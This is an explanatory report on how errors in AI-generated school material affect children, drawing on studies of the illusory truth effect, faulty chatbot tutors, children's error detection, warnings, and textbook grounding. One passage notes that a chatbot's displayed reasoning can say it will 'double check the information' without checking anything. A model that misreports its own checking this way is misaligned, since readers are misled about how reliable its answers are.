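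Repetition can also make a false statement more convincing. Psychologists have found that people rate statements they have met before as truer than new ones, and call this the illusory truth effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) gives the usual explanation that repeated statements are easier to process, and that people learn to treat this ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together. Participants in the study saw trivia statements up to 27 times, and their truth ratings increased with repetition.

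The effect can also last for weeks. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed truth ratings from 567 people immediately after they first saw the statements, and one day, one week and one month later. Repeated statements received higher ratings than new ones at all four points. The effect was not large, with overall averages of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

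Neither of those was a study of children. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) reports that researchers have found the effect in people from 5 to 80 years old, and *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) cites work by Fazio and Sherry as evidence of it in early childhood. Children as young as five can therefore come to believe a statement more because they have heard it before. But adults do too, so these findings are not evidence that children are more susceptible.

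Schools repeat material on purpose, which may increase the risk. A false sentence in an AI-generated reading passage can reappear in the comprehension question, the answer key, the quiz and the revision sheet, especially if a teacher asks the model to make them all from the same passage. A pupil could meet the claim five times in a week and earn a mark for agreeing with it in the quiz, whereas an adult who reads a false search summary may see it only once.

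### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

The most direct experiments on language-model errors and learning have used older learners. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 177 adults and college students as they learned introductory statistics online. The researchers programmed a chatbot to make particular factual errors about the topics. Participants could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines while they worked through practice problems. They could report problems using a button under each answer, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage them to use it.

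Participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true detection rate could be somewhat higher than 15%, but the lower scores suggest that not many did.

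The reasons participants gave are relevant to children. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't protect someone who knows little or has the facts wrong. Others assumed the chatbot knew better because the topic was new to them. Participants with less prior knowledge had larger drops in their scores when they encountered errors, as did women. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience reported fewer.

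Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors reduced self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can succeed at a task. A learner who carefully follows a wrong explanation and keeps getting problems wrong will probably blame herself. A primary pupil has even less reason than an adult to suspect the explanation, since most of what she reads at school is correct.

Tiffany Li suggests that teachers might wait to use chatbots until students know the basics of a concept. This is sensible advice for a statistics course, but primary school pupils meet new concepts in a large share of their lessons, so following it there would rule out many of the uses that teachers and companies have in mind.

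In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on twelve mathematics problems. The first group received accurate feedback from a language model. In the second, half of the feedback contained errors, and in the third, all of it did. The fourth received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after, so the researchers could measure how much each group improved.

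The group whose feedback was always wrong and the group whose feedback was accurate both improved significantly, and by more than the group with no feedback. Learners who received only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems. The more errors learners saw, the less accurate they judged the feedback to be. Steinbach and colleagues think that the learners who received only wrong feedback noticed something was wrong and thought harder as a result. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback. The published summary is inconsistent about whether learners found wrong feedback more or less useful.

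The summary reports no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half of the time. With about 63 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain, but there may be a real reason for the difference. A learner soon stops relying on feedback that is always wrong, but if only half of it is wrong, she has to work out which half. An AI-made worksheet is usually much more accurate than either kind of feedback, with perhaps one false sentence among twenty true ones, so readers have very little reason to suspect an error.

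### Why the two results differ

Li's participants did far worse with errors, while Steinbach's improved even when all of the feedback was wrong. One difference is that Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, while this result in Steinbach's experiment comes from comparing wrong feedback with no feedback. A flawed explanation could be worse than a correct one and still better than none, because it may contain some correct steps or at least make the learner think about the problem again.

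*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which participants practised high-school-level problems with different kinds of help and then took a test alone. Those who had seen incorrect explanations from a language model learned less than those who had seen correct ones, but more than those who had seen only the right answers.

The incorrect explanations in that experiment had arithmetic errors and wrong final answers, but an explanation with such errors can still teach a sound method. Suppose an explanation works out 3 × 14 by adding 3 × 10 and 3 × 4 and then says that 30 + 12 is 43. The answer is wrong, but a pupil who learns the method and adds correctly will get the next problem right. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by a bad method, and a teacher who checks only the answers would keep that explanation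 while rejecting the one for 3 × 14.

The timing of the measurements also matters. Li's percentages come from practice problems that people solved while they could use the faulty chatbot. Some of the fall may therefore reflect wrong answers that people copied without learning much from them, and they may soon forget those answers. Steinbach's percentages come from questions that learners answered again afterwards.

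Finally, the errors probably differed in how easy they were to notice. Li's were individual factual mistakes in otherwise confident answers about an unfamiliar subject, while Steinbach's learners could tell that more errors meant less accuracy. A follow-up by Tiffany Li's team, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the form of an answer also affects how easily people notice errors. People were better at detecting logical errors when the chatbot gave shorter answers, although they did not consult other sources more often.

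If errors harm children who miss them and benefit children who notice them, then errors about history or science are riskier for young children than errors in a counting exercise. Young children cannot see most errors about history or science, but a six-year-old can count the apples in an exercise and find seven where the text says eight. Separate evidence addresses whether children do notice errors and whether obvious ones can help them learn.

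### The Turkish school trial

People often cite a trial at a large high school in Turkey as evidence that AI harms learning. The trial, in autumn 2023, involved nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which came out as a draft in 2024 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

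In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice. One group had its notes and textbook. A second, GPT Base, also had a GPT-4 chat program much like ChatGPT. The third, GPT Tutor, had a version whose prompt included the correct solutions, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

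The table shows the scores from the draft *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* as percentages of full marks, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with GPT Base did better than the first group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. GPT-4's mistakes seem an obvious possible cause. When the researchers asked GPT Base to answer each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning was faulty in 42% of its answers, and in another 8% only the arithmetic was wrong. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, wrote in an article about the draft that the errors "may have been a contributing factor".

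Each exam problem resembled a practice problem, so Bastani and colleagues could test whether pupils did worse in the exam on problems like those GPT Base had got wrong in practice. During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored about 36 percentage points higher than those without it on problems it always solved correctly, but about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always faulty. In the exam, faulty reasoning made an estimated difference of only 3 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

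The researchers therefore think it more likely that pupils used the program as a "crutch". The message pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?" They know arithmetic fairly well and should have caught arithmetic errors more easily than faulty reasoning, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts, as one would expect if pupils were copying answers without reading how the program reached them. Pupils who used GPT Base also did not think they had learned less.

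Based on their figures, errors may still have played some part. Taken at face value, the figures imply that GPT Base would have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points even if it had never made a mistake, and that its errors lowered them by about 2 more, a little over a third of the total. But these estimates are very uncertain. A similar calculation for GPT Tutor, which rarely made mistakes, gives a larger apparent effect of faulty reasoning than for GPT Base, so differences between the problems may be distorting both estimates.

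Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the loss in the exam, but that program differed from the other in two ways. It had correct solutions and it withheld answers, so either change could explain the result. Separating these effects would require a trial with a third program that gave out answers freely and was always right.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so if someone repeated the trial now, copying would probably account for more of any loss than it did then. According to FutureEd, an American education think tank, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work they would learn from.

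The Turkish result also gives only limited reassurance about errors. The pupils may have copied faulty solutions without reading them, which would explain why the faults didn't appear in their exam answers. But a nine-year-old given an AI-made passage about why winter is cold may read it attentively, answer the questions and learn what it says, including any errors.

No study found so far has measured lasting harm to primary pupils from language-model errors, perhaps partly because such a study is difficult to do ethically. Researchers would have to give some children a false explanation and test them weeks or months later, but they also have a duty to correct anything false they teach a child. If they correct it the same afternoon, they cannot find out how long the child would have believed it.

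Invented material is a partial solution because a false belief about a Mido hurts nobody. Researchers could teach children a wrong explanation of how an imaginary animal keeps warm, correct it a week later, and count how many still give it after a month. They could also use errors in materials that schools have already distributed. In Louisville, someone could have asked pupils to name the planets before telling them to tear out the pages, and asked again at the end of term.

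## Whether children notice errors, and whether lessons and warnings help

A child who notices a false sentence can ignore it or ask an adult about it, so the harm from false material depends partly on how often children notice it. The adults and college students who learned statistics from a faulty chatbot reported only about 15% of its errors. Primary pupils in England were much better at spotting a robot's maths mistakes, but they had a lot of help.

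### A robot that got its sums wrong

During UK Robotics Week in 2023, University of Hertfordshire researchers took Pepper, a humanoid robot, into a primary school in Hatfield. *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, describes how 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5, aged roughly 7 to 11, judged the robot's answers to maths questions. The answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had given 29 questions from the Year 3 curriculum. Thirteen of its responses were faulty. Eight had a wrong answer and a wrong explanation, four had a right answer but a wrong explanation, and one was only partly right.

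Each session had at most 20 pupils and covered 20 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, pupils first wrote down their own answer. They then heard Pepper's answer, saw it on a screen, and rated it on a scale of five faces. Whenever the answer or explanation was faulty, Pepper apologised and read out the correct one, and the lead researcher discussed it with the pupils.

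Pupils recognised 72% of the wrong answers as wrong and 77% of the right answers as right. When they had solved the problem correctly themselves, they recognised 81% of the wrong answers. Older pupils did no better than younger ones, although pupils of all ages had Year 3 questions.

The counts in Helal and colleagues' charts also show what pupils did when they got the problem wrong. The table gives the share of Pepper's answers that pupils rated as wrong.

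| Pepper's answer | Pupil had solved the problem | Pupil had not |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4% | 44% |
| Partly right | 18% | 59% |
| Wrong | 81% | 64% |

Pupils seem to have compared Pepper's answer with their own and rejected it if the two differed. This works well when the pupil's own answer is right. Pupils whose own answer was wrong rejected 64% of Pepper's wrong answers but also 44% of its right ones, so some of their correct rejections were probably luck.

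The "partly right" row matters most for school material. Most of its 297 ratings must be for right answers with wrong explanations, because the one incomplete answer could have received at most 77. Pupils who had solved these problems rated 18% of Pepper's answers as wrong and 62% as right. They probably checked the final number and paid little attention to the working. A child who knows that 16/64 is 1/4 may likewise accept working that crosses out the sixes.

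The pupils also had unusually good reasons to be suspicious. Half of the answers were faulty, and someone corrected each fault aloud before the next question, so after a few rounds every child knew that Pepper often made mistakes. The researchers asked pupils to judge every answer, which pupils are never asked to do with a worksheet. Pupils had also tried each problem before they heard Pepper's answer, whereas children often ask a chatbot for homework help because they have no answer yet. Helal and colleagues add that the pupils may have influenced one another. The 72% is therefore probably close to the best one could expect from children of this age, even in arithmetic.

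### Facts that children can't work out

Pupils can't work out whether an animal exists the way they can check a sum by redoing it. Landoni and colleagues cite studies in which only 7% of a group of Dutch 13-year-olds, and 11% of a group of Americans of about the same age, recognised a website about the "Pacific Northwest tree octopus" as a hoax. In another study they cite, fewer than 20% of more than 300 pupils in grades 1 to 5 correctly identified credible websites, and most of the pupils could not describe any way to tell.

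A website has an address and often a named author whom a reader can look up, but an answer from a language model may have neither. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, retell a case that a teacher described to the New York Times. Eighth-graders were researching prophets for a lesson on the graphic novel *Persepolis* when an AI-assisted search produced the claim that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts. The pupils wrote it down without questioning it.

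French pupils of a similar age had trouble judging answers that were far less absurd. In *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) asked 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 to solve six science problems with ChatGPT. Each problem had a picture with information that pupils needed to include in their questions. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, but deliberately left that information out of half of the suggestions. Pupils could ask as many questions as they liked, and they rated every answer.

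The researchers then marked each answer by whether it contained what the problem required. In a problem about fossils in layers of rock, a good answer placed the oldest fossils in the deepest layer. One poor answer placed them 50 km down, which is below the Earth's crust in most places. Many poor answers were too general rather than false, so the results concern the quality of answers more than their truth.

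Abdelghani and colleagues measured pupils' judgement with an index called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of poor answers accepted)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A pupil who accepts 84% of the good answers and 16% of the poor ones scores about 2. A pupil who accepts the same percentage of each scores 0, whether she accepts nearly everything or almost nothing. The French pupils averaged 0.07. The same formula gives about 1.8 for the Hertfordshire ratings taken together, though the younger pupils had the easier task.

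The French pupils asked a follow-up question, or reworded their first one, after only 8% of the poor answers. They judged answers no better on topics they felt confident about. They solved 51% of the problems, although ChatGPT could have solved all of them if asked properly. Pupils who reported knowing more about AI and using it more often were somewhat worse at judging its answers, with a correlation of −0.30. This link is weak and based on self-reports, but it does not support the idea that children learn to spot a chatbot's errors simply by using it.

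Some children test a chatbot before they trust it. For *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) built a chatbot from an OpenAI model to answer questions about astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes. 63 American pupils in grades 1 and 6 to 8 used it for a few minutes each. Most trusted it. Several first asked questions they already knew the answers to. One seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex was, which dinosaur could fly and how big a pterodactyl was, and decided from the replies that the chatbot was reliable.

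Such a test shows little about a model's accuracy on rarer facts, and it can't reveal a mistake that the child and the model share. Scientists classify pterodactyls as a separate group of reptiles from dinosaurs, but a child who thinks they were dinosaurs, as many people do, would mark a chatbot correct for saying so. Another pupil asked when the first Jordan, a basketball shoe, was made, and the chatbot replied that the first Jordans "were released in 1984". Nike made a pair for Michael Jordan that year but didn't sell the shoe to the public until 1985. The pupil would have needed to know that already to catch the error.

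### What makes a wrong answer look right

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, asked children why they believed particular wrong answers. In workshops at an American university, 26 middle-school girls looked at screenshots of five ChatGPT answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers on machine learning, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls marked these three as correct 59% of the time, even though the researchers had just shown them that ChatGPT could be biased.

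The children's reasons for believing the answers were mostly about how the answers looked. They believed the Google Docs instructions because the steps were numbered, and the list of papers because it gave years and the titles fitted the topic. One girl accepted the multiplication because ChatGPT "did the process of normal multiplication". These features are almost no guide to accuracy, but good worksheets usually have them too.

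A child could catch the multiplication error with a rough estimate. Solyst and colleagues list ChatGPT's answer to 32,874 × 34,918 as 1147010, about a thousandth of the true product, 1,147,894,332. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 already gives 900 million. In one of the two workshops, a few girls noticed something odd in ChatGPT's working and did the multiplication themselves. Others saw them and did the same, and only 36% of that group accepted the answer. In the other workshop, very few tried the multiplication, and 67% accepted the answer. Some of those girls reasoned that a computer must be at least as good at multiplication as a calculator.

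The groups were small, with 14 and 12 girls, so chance may explain some of the difference. But all the girls saw the same screenshot and had heard the same introduction. The girls who caught the error did so by checking it, and there is no sign that they were more sceptical about AI at the start.

### Practice with obvious errors

If children check more when they expect errors, adults could give them some errors to find. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, tested this with 122 children aged 4 to 7 in parks around San Francisco.

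In the first experiment, 60 children aged 4 to 6 heard 12 statements about animals from an electronic book and said whether each was right. For half the children, all 12 were true. For the others, four were plainly false, such as a claim that zebras have red and green stripes, shown next to a picture of an ordinary zebra. All the children then turned to a chapter about "zorpies", invented aliens in dark glasses, and heard that every zorpie had exactly three eyes. The screen showed 20 zorpies, and the children could remove the glasses from as many as they liked before deciding whether the claim was true.

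Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.2 zorpies on average, and those who had heard some false ones checked 6.6. A few checked all 20. In the second experiment, 62 children heard statements presented as separate search results in different voices, with between 0% and 80% of them false. The more false statements they had heard, the more zorpies they checked. Older children, especially the seven-year-olds, responded most strongly.

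Every zorpie did have three eyes, so the extra checking found no exceptions in these experiments. To estimate its value, Orticio and colleagues simulated what would have happened if some zorpies had contradicted the claim. As an illustration, if two of the 20 zorpies were exceptions, a child who checked two would find at least one exception with probability 1 − (18/20 × 17/19), or about 19%. A child who checked seven would have a chance of about 59%.

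The children also didn't become cynical. Although some had heard mostly false statements, 115 of the 122 correctly accepted the claim about zorpies. This is encouraging because children who reject everything they hear can't learn from it.

Orticio and colleagues use these results to argue against giving children only carefully filtered material, such as YouTube Kids. A child who never sees a false statement has no reason to check the next one, so she may be less prepared for the errors that get through the filter. Landoni and colleagues make a similar argument about search engines. They worry that too much protection will produce young adults who can't cope with bad information, and would rather show children real searches with an adult beside them.

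The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that a few minutes of true or false statements affect what a child does immediately afterwards, but not whether the effect lasts until the next day or what years of filtered or unfiltered material would do. Research on adults also gives some reason for doubt. One experiment found that blatant misinformation made adults less susceptible to subtler kinds, but Orticio and colleagues report that recent attempts to repeat the result failed.

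A bigger problem is that the children could see the errors, because they knew what zebras look like and had a picture in front of them. Orticio and colleagues say that false statements children can't detect probably won't make them more careful. A six-year-old can't detect most of a language model's errors, so a chatbot that makes up local history may seem to her like the book in which every statement was true, and she would likely check very little. Unfiltered access to such a chatbot exposes her to errors without giving her practice in checking claims.

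A teacher could supply that practice by choosing errors the class can find. The map in the Farnsley planner would suit older primary pupils, who can check "Venecky" against an atlas. The zorpie task also made checking very easy, because one tap revealed the evidence on the same screen. Orticio and colleagues suggest that adults should focus on teaching children where to look for evidence and how to judge it, which is much harder than being suspicious.

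The Moses anecdote comes from a project that gave children practice with an AI program's mistakes. Dangol and colleagues built a game from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed to test AI. A player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In two sessions, 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved puzzles and then pressed a button to see GPT-4o try the same ones.

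The children expected GPT-4o to solve the puzzle. One six-year-old said that AI "kind of knows everything". The children had already solved the puzzle themselves and could compare the two pictures, so when GPT-4o filled in the grid wrongly, they saw the mistake at once and laughed.

The model's written explanations were harder to judge. According to one explanation, the model had turned the middle cells teal and kept the corners white, which made "a frame of teal around a white center". A ten-year-old boy thought the explanation was right and only the picture was wrong. An eleven-year-old noticed that its two sentences contradicted each other, because a grid with white corners and a teal middle can't have a teal frame. Another child said he didn't understand a vaguer explanation.

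By the end, the children described the model as guessing, and one called it stupid. The girls in the workshops run by Solyst and colleagues changed their minds in a similar way once they learned which ChatGPT answers were wrong. One asked why anyone should trust it with medical questions if it couldn't multiply. The researchers call this "disillusionment", meaning a more realistic idea of what the program can do. The girls didn't become hostile to AI, and some went on to suggest it might one day cure cancer.

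Neither project tested whether the children became better at catching other errors. The girls' question about medicine shows sensible caution, but it wouldn't help them decide which of two medical answers was false. These demonstrations also go out of date, because newer models solve most of the original ARC puzzles and can multiply large numbers correctly. A class that tried the same activities today might conclude that AI programs no longer make mistakes.

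### Warnings

The easiest way to prepare children for errors is to tell them that chatbots make mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school, aged 18 and 19. About half spent an average of just over four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. The others read only a brief general introduction.

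All the students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from GPT-4o, and decided whether to use each answer. Four of the answers were wrong. The puzzles came from a competition for seventh- and eighth-graders, so the mathematics was within the students' reach. Even so, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers.

| | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 56% | 81% |
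| Full explanation | 49% | 63% |

The difference in wrong answers could be due to chance, and with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The fall in right answers was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the explanation made students reject more answers, both right and wrong, and did not help them tell the two apart. *d′* was about 0.7 for the students who read the introduction and 0.4 for those who read the full explanation, using the French study's formula.

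Students who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. They rejected GPT-4o's wrong suggestions 69 times, then chose the correct answer from the four other options only 22 times, or 32%, when guessing would have given 25%. On two of the puzzles, they chose correctly just three times in 35 attempts. Many seem to have suspected an error without knowing what it was. Puppart and Aru also found that students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

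Many chatbots display an even shorter warning, a line saying they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, with 252 seventh-graders aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message that only asked them to read the guidance carefully.

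Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints than those who did not (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but they made about as many errors and took about as long. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made pupils more thoughtful or less sure of themselves. But the hints came from Maddox, so a pupil who doubted the fox would do better to check with a textbook or a friend. The researchers did not measure whether pupils did so.

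The experiment also couldn't show whether a warning helps pupils catch errors, because the researchers had written all the hints in advance and made sure they were correct. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the effect on learning is unknown too.

A program can also express doubt about its answers. Tiffany Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot, tested a chatbot that always sounded uncertain. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that expressions of doubt need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using a chatbot need some other reason to keep working.

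All three warnings share the weakness of applying equally to every answer. If one answer in twenty is wrong, a warning on all twenty doesn't help a pupil find it. She can only trust all of them a little less, including the nineteen that are correct. A warning on only the doubtful answers would be much more useful, but the program would have to be able to identify them.

### From knowing to checking

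Older pupils often know that AI programs make mistakes and still don't check. Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students on a summer course in June 2025 in *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*. Before any teaching, all 19 agreed that language models can produce false information. They then had to answer questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour, which was too recent to be in the models' training text. They also had to find ten links supporting one side of a debate.

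In the first task, eight of the 19 students relied on a chatbot without checking its answers. In the second, ten made sure all their links existed. Only four students took precautions in both tasks, so a student who was careful in one was not reliably careful in the other. Understanding the cause of an error did not make much difference either. The only student who had explained that a model's training text stops at a certain date used a chatbot for current events without checking its answers.

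The students then took a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on why models hallucinate and how to guard against it. Only one student had mentioned the date limit before the lesson, and 16 did afterwards. Their behaviour improved strongly for current events but hardly changed for links. Grace Li and colleagues compare this with online privacy, which many people say they value but do little to protect.

Effort may explain the difference between the two tasks. For a question about a concert, a student can avoid the problem by using a search engine instead of a chatbot. To check ten links, she has to open each one and read enough to see whether it is relevant. The result is tentative because the study had 19 volunteers from a college-preparation course and asked only two current-events questions after the lesson. Younger pupils would probably find both kinds of check harder.

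Children who design chatbots also don't always apply what they know about errors. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 American learners aged about 7 to 18 made their own chatbots. The learners wrote instructions and set four sliders from 1 to 3. One slider controlled how confident the chatbot sounded, from hedging its answers at 1 to stating them flatly at 3.

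After the workshops, middle- and high-school pupils reported knowing more about hallucinations. Yet middle-school pupils had set confidence to 2.6 on average, and elementary pupils to 2.7, compared with 2.3 for high-school pupils. No elementary pupil chose the lowest setting. The age groups attended different kinds of workshop, so age may not fully explain the gap.

Some of the younger pupils also considered a chatbot trustworthy if it did what it was meant to do, even if its answers were wrong. Of the 34 hobby chatbots that middle-school pupils made, five gave wrong answers on purpose and five talked nonsense. One pupil who had made a deliberately wrong chatbot and a science chatbot called both "pretty trustworthy" because they worked as intended. This is a reasonable use of the word, since people also trust machines such as lifts to work. But a teacher who asks a class whether a chatbot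 is trustworthy may get answers about whether it works, and would learn more by asking whether a particular sentence is true.

The workshops may also have given some pupils the false impression that better instructions stop a chatbot from making things up. Ozturk and colleagues wanted every pupil to encounter hallucinations, so their software secretly made replies wrong whenever it classified a pupil's instructions as unclear, and stopped once the instructions improved. One middle-school pupil added the rule "always double-check information before telling it to the user" and reported that it helped a lot, citing as evidence that the chatbot's displayed reasoning now included the words "double check the information".

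The rule may have worked only because the software then stopped inserting errors. In an ordinary chatbot, clear instructions can help, but a model that writes "double check the information" has not necessarily checked anything. A pupil who believes it has may feel she no longer needs to check.

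## Tying answers to vetted sources and checking them by machine

A developer can give a model a vetted source to write from, such as a textbook that teachers have already approved. This is called grounding, and it gives the model new information to check its answer against, which telling it to double-check does not. The most common form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. A developer can also have another program inspect the finished text.

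### From a textbook page to an answer

Suppose a seven-year-old types "Will a magnet pick up my drinks can?" into a program that holds her school's science textbook. The developer has divided the book into passages of about a paragraph each. One is the sentence about magnets from earlier, which says they attract iron but not aluminium. Another, forty pages later, explains that drinks cans are usually aluminium, which factories can melt and reuse.

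The program turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then does the same with the question. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a neat meaning, but two are enough to show the idea. Let the first number rise with talk of magnets and the second with talk of cans. The question might become (4, 3), the magnet passage (12, 5) and the recycling passage (5, 12). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

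cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

The magnet passage scores (48 + 15)/(5 × 13), or 0.97, and the recycling passage scores (20 + 36)/(5 × 13), or 0.86. A passage about volcanoes would score much lower than either.

Some systems then re-sort the best candidate documents with a slower method. In *EduMod-LLM* (2025), a design for course assistants, one method uses GPT-4o to check whether each document is relevant to the student's question and ranks the documents by the probability the model gives to a "yes" answer.

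Finally, the model receives the question and the best few passages, with instructions to use only these passages, cite the one that supports each sentence, and indicate when they don't contain the answer. The child's question needs two passages, one on magnets and one on recycling, because neither page covers both magnets and cans. A good reply would be, "No. Drinks cans are usually aluminium (page 54), and magnets don't pull aluminium (page 14)."

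If she had asked who built the chapel in her village, the program would still have ranked some passage as the closest match, even if none answered her question. To decline, it needs a minimum score for passages, or a model that can detect when they don't answer the question.

### Where grounding fails

A passage can match a question's topic without answering it. "Do magnets work under water?" will score well against every passage on magnets, even if none of them mentions water. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) tested a program with 25 questions that its documents could not answer. The program generally refused fewer of them as it was given more passages. Extra passages help with some questions, but they also give the model more material for building an answer it should not give.

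A model may also be given the right passage and still answer from memory. Researchers test for this by changing the answer in a passage, such as a name, and seeing which version the model gives. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used this method on Llama 2 and other small models of the time, because nobody could predict whether they would follow the passage or their memory. In a school, the risk is greatest when a textbook corrects an error still found across most of the web.

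A model that answers only from a supplied text can repeat that text's errors. For *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), researchers gave a model this restriction and then tampered with the text. The model's accuracy fell because it had no other permitted source. Even without tampering, a textbook can cause the same problem when it goes out of date. One printed in March 2023 may name Jupiter as the planet with the most moons, and a model restricted to that book will still give that answer today, even if it would have named Saturn without the book.

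Citations can also mislead, because the model usually writes them itself. It might write "Magnets don't pull aluminium because it is too light (page 14)" when page 14 supports only the first half and the model invented the reason. A child who sees a page number will probably assume that the page supports the whole sentence. A program that shows the textbook's own words beside the claim makes the mismatch easier to notice.

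A model is especially likely to misstate a correctly cited passage when it writes for primary school children. Asked for simple words, it might write "Magnets pull metal (page 14)", which cites the right page but is false because magnets attract only some metals. Quoting the textbook exactly would avoid this error, but the original sentence is far too hard for a seven-year-old.

### What declining to answer costs

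A calculation with made-up figures shows how these failures add up. Suppose a model without a textbook gets 10% of a class's questions wrong. With the textbook, the program finds the right passage for 90% of the questions, and the model follows that passage faithfully 97% of the time. For the other 10% of questions, it relies on memory and makes mistakes as often as before. The overall error rate is then

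0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.037, or 3.7%

Nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors come from questions where the program found the right passage. Even a perfect search would only lower the error rate to 3%, so a developer in this position should work on faithfulness first. The calculation assumes that a wrong passage does no harm. If wrong passages misled the model into making mistakes on 40% of the questions where the program found them, instead of 10%, the total error rate would be 6.7%.

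The program could instead decline whenever it lacks the right passage.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No textbook | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Textbook, always answers | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Textbook, declines half the time when the passage is missing | 91.8% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Textbook, always declines when the passage is missing | 87.3% | 2.7% | 10% |

Always declining to answer removes one percentage point of wrong answers and nine points of right ones, so it is worth doing only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. But if the model's memory is wrong 60% of the time on questions about one village, declining those questions removes six wrong answers for every four right ones, and few teachers would object to that.

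*In RAG We Trust?* measured one case of this tradeoff. The model was about six percentage points more accurate with no text than with passages found by an untampered search. When it had to use those passages, it got eight questions wrong that it had answered correctly from memory. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when the search didn't find the answer.

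Textbook questions can give the opposite result. *PustakAI* (2025) tested Llama 4 Scout on questions from India's national school textbooks in English and science. Without the textbook passage, it did very badly, although it did very well on a set of general-knowledge questions that may have been in its training data. Scores improved noticeably when models had the passage. Some of the gap may not reflect false answers, because a question written from a particular page often expects the points made on that page. The two studies are still consistent, because a textbook is most useful for material the model has hardly seen, while Kaepernick is famous enough that a model does worse when it ignores what it learned about him in training.

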